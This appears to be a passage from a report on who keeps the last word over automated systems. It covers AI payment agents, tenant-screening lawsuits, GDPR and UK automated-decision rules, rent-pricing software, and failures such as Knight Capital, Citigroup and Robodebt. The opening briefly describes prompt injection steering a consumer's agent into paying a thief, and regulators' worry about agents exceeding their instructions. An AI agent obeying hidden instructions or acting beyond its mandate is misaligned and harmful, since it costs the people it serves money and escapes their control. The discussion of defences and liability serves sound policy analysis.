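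An American consumer would face a similar difficulty. The commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the consumer's card or code through fraud. With prompt injection, the fraudster obtains neither, because the consumer's own agent makes the payment. On one point her claim would be stronger than that of the shopper with too many groceries, because she would have received no benefit.

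RUSI distinguishes between permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose who receives the money. A £1,000 payment limit only caps the size of each theft. If an agent could pay only bank accounts that the owner had approved, a hidden instruction to pay any other account would fail whatever the amount.

### Who should write the rules

In March, Britain's FCA promised to consider whether AI payments needed new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, later named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues, Pinsent Masons reports. She also warned against "walled gardens", closed systems in which each company's agents work only with its partners. She considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does.

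In a consultation that closed on 6 October, the Treasury asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should adapt. It plans to keep core consumer protections in legislation and make its reforms through further regulations. A week after the consultation closed, Nikhil Rathi told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI for now, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also intends its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses could show how often a limit or a person stops a bad payment, which can't be learned from lists of losses.

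The FCA and three other regulators published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) on 30 October, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) says the regulators want businesses to consider how consumers give an agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. In November, the regulators also wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms, and later that month the FCA issued guidance for companies that plan to offer such agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed, and that some of these products may need its authorisation before launch.

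American authorities disagree more. Goodwin notes that the current legal framework doesn't specifically address payments by AI agents, so Regulation E, which the CFPB administers, has to cover them. In 2026, federal banking agencies left such agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). New York's enforcement attorney went further than a warning about terms of service and said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

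Banks have reason to support that view. RUSI reports that Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, warned in October about "rogue agents" and told customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". Some participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable feared that regulators would place the burden on banks simply because they can reach them, while AI companies and the designers of payment standards remained unregulated. UK Finance, which represents about 300 financial firms, nevertheless says in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that the technology offers significant opportunities.

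Consumers appear cautious about letting AI buy things for them. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but if even half of that 60% did, a provider would have a good commercial reason to refund the $60 without waiting for a court to decide who owed it.

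Card networks can act faster than legislators. Their registration rules already provide a way to identify agents and the companies behind them, and the networks can fine or exclude members. But Goodwin points out that even if a provider follows a network's rules, a customer can still sue it for exceeding its authority. Network rules also can't reduce a consumer's statutory rights. Merchants could gain power too, since participants in the roundtable expected them to decide which agents may shop on their sites. A shopper might then have a valid mandate that only the largest companies' agents could use.

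This suggests that the networks should set technical standards for identity and public authorities should decide who bears a loss by default. A bank needs a reliable way to recognise an agent, but a network owned by its shareholders has no particular claim to decide whether a shopper, a grocer or an AI company should lose $60. Public authorities would also have to keep the identity standards open to smaller companies to avoid Breeden's walled gardens.

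Better liability rules would not give banks all the information they need. PYMNTS notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA commissioned, includes a plan for the infrastructure that AI agents in finance would need. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the plan includes "goal data" about what an agent is trying to achieve and for whom. If the payment request included the shopper's $200 limit, the bank could block a $260 purchase before any money moved, without seeing the rest of the shopping list. Brokers block orders above a customer's credit limit in much the same way.

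## Housing: who made the decision?

A bank can refund a bad $60 purchase months later, but a landlord who wrongly turned a family away can't give back the time they went without that home. Many landlords pay outside companies to screen applicants, so either the landlord or the company may have made the decision to refuse someone. The company can say the landlord decided, while the landlord can say it relied on the company. Courts and legislators disagree about when a person who accepts a program's result has made a decision.

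### "Record(s) Found"

Carmen Arroyo rented a one-bedroom flat in Windham, Connecticut. An accident in 2015 left her son Mikhail unable to walk or talk, and in April 2016 she asked to move with him into a two-bedroom flat in the same building. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran more than 120,000 homes across the United States. It checked Mikhail's background with CrimSAFE, a program from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

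The trial judge's findings in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (US District Court for the District of Connecticut, 2023) describe how CrimSAFE works. The program searches a database of over half a billion criminal records and reports only those that meet the landlord's criteria. The landlord fills in a grid with a row for each of 36 kinds of offence and four columns, which separate felonies from lesser crimes and convictions from charges. In each of the 144 boxes, the landlord enters how many years back the program should look, up to 99 for a conviction and seven for a charge. This filter can help applicants. In one pool of applicants, CoreLogic's unfiltered product found a criminal record for 14%, while CrimSAFE reported one for only 6%.

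On 26 April the on-site manager typed in Mikhail's details. The program returned the message "Record(s) Found", with instructions to verify that the records applied to him and then follow the building's screening policies. She could not verify anything because Winn had changed the settings so that only senior managers could open the records. Its executives feared that on-site staff would be influenced by their leasing commissions. The manager told Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

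CoreLogic first asked Arroyo for a power of attorney, which Mikhail was unable to grant, and later for a court certificate with a visible seal, which she never managed to supply. She did not learn until December, after a local charity took up her case, that the record was a shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge had never led to a conviction, and it was withdrawn the following April after she sent the court Mikhail's medical history.

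A regional manager had meanwhile referred the matter to Winn's vice presidents. According to the plaintiffs, nobody at the company opened the full report to reconsider the application. Winn told Connecticut's human rights commission that it didn't know the facts behind the criminal findings, and that it based its decisions on the vendor's results because it had "trust" in them. Winn accepted Mikhail in June 2017, fourteen months after refusing him, and later paid $50,000 to settle the complaint.

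Winn could have approved Mikhail on any day of those fourteen months. It had the formal authority, and a few of its executives could get the information they needed to use that authority. But Winn had designed the process so that the person who gave the answer knew almost nothing about the case.

### Why the screening company won

Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a charity, sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act. The Act forbids anyone to refuse a home, or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. Even without intent to discriminate, a practice can violate the Act if it disproportionately harms one group and lacks a good justification. The plaintiffs argued that refusals based on criminal records disproportionately harm Black and Latino applicants.

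CoreLogic won this part of the case at trial and again in the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, 2026). The trial judge had first asked whether the Act covered CoreLogic at all, and the appeals court corrected her on this point. The Act excludes no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable even though it doesn't rent out housing.

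A plaintiff must still prove that the company directly caused the refusal, not just that it could foresee it. Under what the court called the "first-step" rule, a defendant is liable only for harm that occurs at the first step after its conduct. CoreLogic supplied a program. Winn then chose which records mattered, how far back to look, who could read the full report, what message the staff received, whether to investigate and whether to approve the applicant. The court found that the refusal came several steps after CoreLogic's conduct, too far along for the company to be liable.

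The default settings also weakened the plaintiffs' case. CoreLogic gave every new user full access to the records, so Winn had to switch that access off for its on-site staff. The court dismissed the charity's own claim because spending money on a campaign against CoreLogic didn't count as an injury.

Dunn, Webber and Kirschner (2023) argued in *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* that a landlord's power to override a result doesn't break the chain of causation. In their view, an applicant with an adverse report starts from a presumption of refusal and has to persuade somebody to make an exception, which makes housing harder to obtain even if the exception is made. They also pointed out that CoreLogic alone decided which crimes belonged in each category and which date to count from when a record had several.

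CoreLogic's advertising supported them too. In August 2015, less than nine months before the refusal, it offered Winn a product that gave Winn's staff "an accept/decline leasing decision". By 2016 the default message was "Record(s) Found", which a trial witness described as a soft way of saying "you're declined".

The plaintiffs relied most heavily on *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), an employment case. Two supervisors who resented a hospital technician's service as a military reservist complained about him to an executive. The executive, who didn't share their bias, reviewed his file herself and dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that her independent judgment didn't automatically prevent the supervisors' bias from counting as a cause of the dismissal. The plaintiffs argued that their case was stronger, since nobody at Winn had reviewed anything.

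The Second Circuit said that *Staub* applies when someone manipulates a decision-maker into acting as a "mere conduit" for that person's own discrimination. CoreLogic had supplied accurate records that matched Winn's criteria, so any discrimination in the policy began with Winn.

This answer persuasively explains where the policy came from, but it doesn't address another of the plaintiffs' comparisons. Since the 1970s, American courts have held letting agents liable for turning away Black applicants on a landlord's instructions, even though the landlord made the rule and could have overruled the agent. Dunn and colleagues argued that CoreLogic was in the same position, except that it used a program instead of a clerk. The appeals court didn't discuss those cases. It might have distinguished them by saying that a letting agent refuses applicants directly, whereas CrimSAFE only sent a message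 to someone who did.

The ruling still leaves a landlord answerable for the criteria it sets, because it can't blame the program for applying them. But the ruling gives a screening company little reason, under this Act, to make sure anyone reads a record before refusing the applicant. Neither court weighed the plaintiffs' statistics on race, so the case doesn't settle whether using CrimSAFE harmed Black and Latino renters.

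### A score that landlords couldn't adjust

Six days after CoreLogic won its trial in July 2023, Judge Kelley of the federal court in Massachusetts let a similar lawsuit, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, go ahead. A court filing by the US Department of Justice shows that SafeRent was the same company under a new name. The judge had to decide whether renters with housing vouchers had a plausible claim over a different product, the SafeRent Score.

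The score uses credit history, other debts and past evictions to rate how well an applicant is likely to do as a tenant. According to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*, the lawsuit alleged that Black and Hispanic voucher holders received disproportionately low scores, even though the vouchers paid most of their rent. Mary Louis, one of the plaintiffs, offered references covering years of prompt payment. She said the management company replied that it took no appeals and couldn't override the screening result.

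SafeRent's lawyers made the same defence as CoreLogic. They argued that the company only scored applicants and that landlords decided whether to accept them (Insurance Journal, 2024). Kelley rejected this at the first stage of the case. The plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, reproduces passages of her order. In them, she reasoned that if, as alleged, landlords chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated it and could not change the algorithm, then SafeRent "effectively controls the decision to approve or reject a rental application".

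The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Winn wrote the rule that CoreLogic's program applied to exclude Mikhail, whereas SafeRent wrote its own rule and took only a cut-off from the landlord. The Second Circuit's phrase "mere conduit" leaves room to hold a vendor liable when it writes the rule itself. The rulings also came at different stages. Kelley had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, while the Connecticut judge had heard ten days of evidence.

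The claims against SafeRent never went to trial. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of more than $2.2 million, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside organisation had validated the score. That commitment addresses the problem more directly than the money does, because a landlord who receives no score has to look at the applicant's references.

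### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies when a decision is made about an individual, is based only on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

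The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has considered whether the second condition can still be met when a lender's employee signs each refusal. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the company gave her only a general outline because it regarded the method as a trade secret.

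SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the lender's independent decision, according to the National Law Review. The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so bank staff made little difference to the result.

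The Court was also worried about a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the lender decides, the applicant has to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender doesn't know how the score was produced. Arroyo faced a similar gap in Connecticut. Winn wrote in its refusal letter that CoreLogic had not made the decision and couldn't give specific reasons for it, but Winn told the state commission that it was "not privy to the exact details".

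The ruling has two limits. The phrase "in almost all cases" came from the German court that referred the dispute, and the CJEU accepted it without examining lenders' records. It is unclear whether a lender that refuses 60% of applicants with low scores is drawing strongly on those scores. Michalsons also notes that the case went back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

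Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so where no exception applies, it protects even people who have never heard of it. The same reasoning would probably cover a tenant-screening score that European landlords follow almost every time. CrimSAFE is a harder case because it applied the landlord's own criteria and calculated no probability, although the on-site manager in Windham had nothing else to base a decision on.

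### Britain asks whether the person was involved

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under section 80, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone, as a tenant score does.

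The Act also changes the legal consequences when a program makes the decision alone. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The ban remains mainly for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. A landlord's program that uses only other data may refuse an applicant without human involvement. The landlord must then tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

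Under this arrangement, a person may get involved only after the refusal, when the flat may already be taken. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removes an existing right for most decisions and misses a chance to clarify the safeguards.

Much depends on the word "meaningful", which the Act doesn't define further. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review of automated decisions in the UK, says the review must be "more than a token gesture" and should be timely and competent. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful, and these could either allow or rule out approval by a single click.

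The same section of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a different test for the intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore does not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never took it. The test resembles the American rule on private recommendations to agencies, under which an agency's right to refuse is enough.

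### A manager who always agrees

Suppose the manager of the 200 flats receives 300 applications in a year. The screening program marks 40 for refusal, and she refuses all 40.

| Test | What matters | Effect of the 40 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| *CoreLogic* (Second Circuit) | Whether the vendor directly caused the refusal | Probably none, if the landlord set the criteria and could have approved the applicant |
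| *Louis v. SafeRent* (claims not tried) | Whether the vendor effectively controlled the decision | They support a claim against the vendor, if it alone designed the score |
| *OQ v Land Hessen* (SCHUFA) | Whether the user draws strongly on the score | Strong evidence that the score was the decision |
| UK Act, general rule | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | They raise doubts, but her work on each file matters more |
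| UK Act, intelligence services | Whether a person had an opportunity to intervene | None |

As with RealPage's customers, the manager's agreement with the program doesn't by itself show whether she has automation bias or read all 40 files and found the program right. The European test covers a biased manager but may also cover a careful one, because it depends mainly on how closely results follow scores. Under *CoreLogic*, the vendor isn't liable in either case. The general British rule is the only one of the five meant to distinguish between the two, which also makes it the hardest to apply.

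A landlord can make the British question easier to answer with little work. If the manager spends half an hour on each of the 40 files and writes down her reason, the work takes 20 hours a year. In 2018, Winn's settings produced 762 reports of disqualifying records, covering about 2.2% of its applicants. At half an hour each, one person could have read them all in about ten weeks. Speed and volume make it impractical for a person to approve each action on a trading desk or in a grid control room, but they do little to justify refusing housing applicants whose files no one has read.

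### Forty landlords and one adviser

Rent-setting software can harm people even if every landlord reads every recommendation. RealPage's customers could reject any suggested rent and turn off automatic acceptance, so under the reasoning in *CoreLogic*, each rent would be the landlord's decision.

Antitrust liability can depend on whether competitors made their decisions independently. The Justice Department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their leases, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to their rivals. If forty landlords in one city did this, each could still set its own final rents, but renters might face something close to a single seller. In 2024 the Department and the Federal Trade Commission argued, in a lawsuit over a rival product from Yardi, that competitors can't lawfully agree to use a shared pricing algorithm, even if each may depart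 from its recommendations.

Sharing data seems to matter more than sharing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software didn't pass one hotel's confidential information to another, and the court held that the separate licences didn't restrain competition.

RealPage's settlement with the Department follows the same logic. The company may no longer use competitors' non-public data when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least twelve months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that held back price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The terms on automatic acceptance and overrides make it easier for a landlord to reject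 the software's recommendations, but the limits on data protect renters even if she keeps accepting them.

Cities and states have also passed laws on rent-setting software. In 2024, San Francisco became the first American city to ban the sale and use of software that sets rents using competitors' non-public data, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis followed. New York's statewide law took effect in December 2025. It covers both landlords and vendors, and applies to software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. RealPage challenged the law in court, arguing that it restricts free speech. That argument depends on treating the software's recommendations as mere advice, and a vendor would make the same claim to deny that it had set the rent.

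California's test focuses more on who decides the price. Since January 2026, the state's antitrust statute has forbidden anyone to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm while coercing another person to adopt the recommended price. A vendor that only suggests $2,100 for a flat would be safe under that clause, but one that threatened to cancel the contracts of landlords who refused might not be. It is less clear whether a court would treat milder pressure, such as demanding a written reason for each refusal, as coercion.

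### Acts that software can't perform

The law reserves some housing decisions for someone other than the landlord, so her software may not make them, however closely she supervises it. Suppose the 200 flats were in England and had electronic locks. The landlord's program could detect that a tenant had stopped paying, send reminders and draft a notice. If it then cancelled the tenant's door code, it would be carrying out an eviction, which the landlord generally can't do herself.

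Under the Housing Act 1988, a landlord can end an assured tenancy, the usual kind in private renting, only by getting a possession order from a court and having bailiffs or enforcement officers carry it out. The Protection from Eviction Act 1977 makes it a crime to deprive a residential occupier of their home unlawfully, punishable by up to two years in prison. There are exceptions, such as lodgers who share living space with the landlord, but using a remote lock is not one of them. The landlord has a defence if she reasonably believed that the tenant had moved out. A program's inference from three weeks without a door opening might not be reasonable, since the tenant could be in hospital.

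The court checks facts that the landlord's software may have wrong. Since May 2026, when the Renters' Rights Act 2025 ended "no-fault" evictions in private renting, a landlord has had to prove one of the grounds in the statute. One ground requires at least three months' unpaid rent, both when the landlord gives notice and at the hearing. Suppose the rent is £1,000 a month and the software shows a debt of £3,000. If the tenant proves that the software credited a £500 payment to another flat, the debt is £2,500 and that ground fails. Rent that is unpaid only because a welfare payment hasn't arrived doesn't count towards the three months, and a rent ledger wouldn't normally show why a payment is missing.

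If the landlord proves three months' arrears, the judge has to order possession. In such cases a judge may agree with landlords nearly every time, as the manager did with her program. Unlike the manager, the judge doesn't work for the landlord, hears the tenant first and acts before anyone loses a home.

In England, the Local Authorities (Contracting Out of Allocation of Housing and Homelessness Functions) Order 1996 lets a council authorise an outside body to do much of the work of allocating homes and handling homelessness applications. The council must keep certain functions, including adopting the allocation scheme that sets out who gets priority. A contractor may therefore decide that a family qualifies for a three-bedroom home under the scheme, but may not change the scheme to put key workers ahead of families.

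Councils can hand over some important decisions. In *De-Winter Heald v Brent* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a council could lawfully contract out its internal reviews of homelessness decisions. The applicants had objected that an outside reviewer who depended on councils for business wouldn't be independent enough.

Ministers made the order under the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994, which protects the council's authority. An authorisation can last no more than ten years, and the council can revoke it at any time. The council can also keep exercising the function itself while the authorisation is in force. The law generally treats the contractor's acts as the council's own. Revocation may still be expensive, because the contractor can treat the contract as broken and claim compensation.

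The 1994 Act allows a council to authorise a "person" or that person's employees, and a program is neither. A council could hire a company that uses software to sort applications, but the company would hold the power. If the company let the program decide alone, an applicant could question, as Sales did in the case of ministers, whether a power to delegate to a person covers a machine. The council would have a right to revoke the authorisation, but to use it, the council would need enough housing officers of its own to take the work back.

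## Investigations of failures: six ways the last word was lost

In six well-documented failures, automated systems did serious damage although the people in charge had anywhere from a few seconds to more than four years to act. Depending on the case, those people lacked a way to stop the system, information, attention, legal authority, the power to intervene, or time. Regulators, courts or official panels investigated five of the failures. No official body reported on the sixth, at the lending program Compound, but Compound's transactions and votes are public.

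### Knight Capital: no procedure for stopping

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through the fault in the earlier trading example, an algorithm that keeps buying after it has filled its parent order. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's order router was meant to receive parent orders from the firm's other systems and send child orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent order.

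Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's eight servers. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012 it installed new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the old function's on-off setting to activate the new code. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

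From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the router processed 212 customer orders with the old code and, without the counter to stop it, kept sending child orders for them. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

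Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged because trading volume was so high. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where this one came from.

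The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so more orders activated it and the problem grew.

Knight's staff could have limited the loss without understanding the fault. The final loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the router ran, so disconnecting it after five minutes could have saved most of the money. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The router handled at least 1% of trading in listed American shares, so a technician who disconnected it on a hunch would have delayed customers' orders and might have had to defend the decision alone. A stop function therefore needs a rule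 on who may use it and the minimum evidence they need.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, connected its capital limits to its orders and responded to incidents. The case was the first that the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but didn't review whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

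### The 2003 blackout: alarms that failed silently

Knight's staff could see almost at once that something was wrong, but operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had much less information on 14 August 2003. Their control-room software was supposed to collect readings from the grid and sound an alarm when a line failed or a reading went outside its limits. BTW Media, following the official investigation, puts the failure of the alarm and logging function at about 14:14. The operators got no warning that it had failed, so the lack of alarms made the grid appear normal.

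The grid was within its operating limits shortly before 15:05:41, when FirstEnergy lost a 345-kilovolt line that had touched a tree. More lines failed over the next hour. When one line fails, the others have to carry its power, which heats them and makes them sag closer to the trees below. The situation remained controllable for about an hour after the first failure. According to Shepard (2003), in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, the loss of one more line, Sammis-Star, then set off a cascade across eight American states and Canada that left 50 million people without power.

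The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported investigators' conclusion that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Its operators had the authority and the switches to do this, but it would have cut off thousands of customers, and they had no reason to act because their alarm system wasn't showing them the problem.

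The operators did have some clues. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* records that one of them was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked power plants for support. The Midwest system operator should also have been watching the region, but somebody there serviced a tool that updated the grid data every five minutes and didn't restore it properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quotes the investigators: "Thinking the system had been successfully restored, the analyst went to lunch."

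NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to what people and organisations did or neglected to do, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". That seems right, because software will sometimes fail, and a utility can have a second program check that the alarm program is still running, or require its computer staff to tell the control room about every fault. The operators lacked information because nobody had made sure they would learn of such a failure.

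FirstEnergy had broken at least four of the industry's reliability standards and the Midwest operator two, but the standards were voluntary. The first recommendation in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in 2005. NERC's current rules on assessing the grid and on outages of monitoring equipment address the same weaknesses.

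### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London overrode hundreds of warnings. Two regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, adds the history of the firm's controls.

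The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's order. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket of orders in 349 stocks, worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked the value on the screen, and the mistake looked correct because the screen showed the expected −58,000,000. The program calculated the value by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so it used −1 as the price. Other fields showed the true value.

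At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without reading to the end of the list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and showed only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. A last box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

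Automatic controls blocked or suspended most of the basket:

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | $248 billion |
| The trading system didn't accept them | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after selling began | $163 billion |
| They were still for sale when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| The firm sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

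Two teams should have noticed the problem. The team that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that desk called other traders and read the newswires to find out why. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

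The trader discovered the mistake by accident at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million, which was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

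The trader had the authority and a button to cancel, and the last box showed the correct order of magnitude. But the trader was inattentive, and the design of the warnings encouraged this, because people who regularly see long lists of warnings about harmless orders learn to dismiss them. The firm's New York desk had used a better safeguard since 2013, a hard block on the total value of a basket, but the firm hadn't installed it in London. The FCA concluded that the same block would have prevented the incident.

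Other limits had weakened without anyone reviewing them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed one of their limits 985 times without the required approval. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were poor.

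Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added a hard block of $4 billion on the total value of any basket, cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5% threshold. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. The new block would stop another $444 billion basket, but it is almost 70 times the size of the trade the trader intended, so a smaller mistake would have to trigger one of the other limits to be stopped.

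### Robodebt: a formula without legal authority

The Australian officials who ran Robodebt had no legal authority for what the system did, although they had plenty of time and could have switched it off on any day. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used software to compare the earnings welfare recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the system divided the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate how much benefit the person should have received. But the law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

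Suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then takes a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Her tax record shows A$26,000. The system would average this to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job, and could generate a debt even though she had reported everything correctly. She might need payslips from several years earlier to disprove it.

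The system's arithmetic was right, so checking it wouldn't have helped her. An official had to ask whether the formula was lawful, and some did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. The 2015 cabinet proposal didn't mention it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so the scheme continued for other people.

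The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money or cancelled the debts, and paid another A$112 million. After the Royal Commission published its evidence, the recipients' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

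In this case the last word belonged to Parliament, which had written the fortnightly test into the statute. If ministers preferred an annual test, they could have asked Parliament to change the law. The Royal Commission recommended a clearer legal framework for automated decisions in government services.

### Compound: everyone could see it and nobody could stop it

Compound is a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain. It rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. At the end of September 2021, an update they had approved took effect. A small error in how it calculated rewards let some users claim far more COMP than the program owed them. The error put about 280,000 tokens at risk, worth more than $80 million, but did not endanger users' deposits.

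The fault became public within hours, and programmers soon had a repair ready. Robert Leshner, founder of the company that first developed Compound, explained that nobody could turn off the payments. The rules required about seven days for any change: two for review, three for voting and two before the new code took effect. In an emergency, a small group could pause some functions, such as new borrowing, but not the payment of rewards. A few days later, somebody used a function open to the public that moved roughly 200,000 more tokens to the faulty part of the program, where users could claim them too.

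Leshner could only ask people to return the tokens. He offered to let them keep 10% and threatened to report the rest to the tax authorities as income, but later apologised for the threat. Some people returned their tokens. The repair took effect only after the voting process had ended.

The delay was meant to give users time to read a proposal and withdraw their money if they disliked it, so that a few large holders couldn't rewrite the program overnight. But the faulty update had gone through the same process, and the voters hadn't noticed the error. Compound could have kept the delay for changes to its rules and let a small group suspend payments immediately. That group could have inconvenienced users for a week but couldn't have taken their money.

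### The Iberian blackout: 24 seconds

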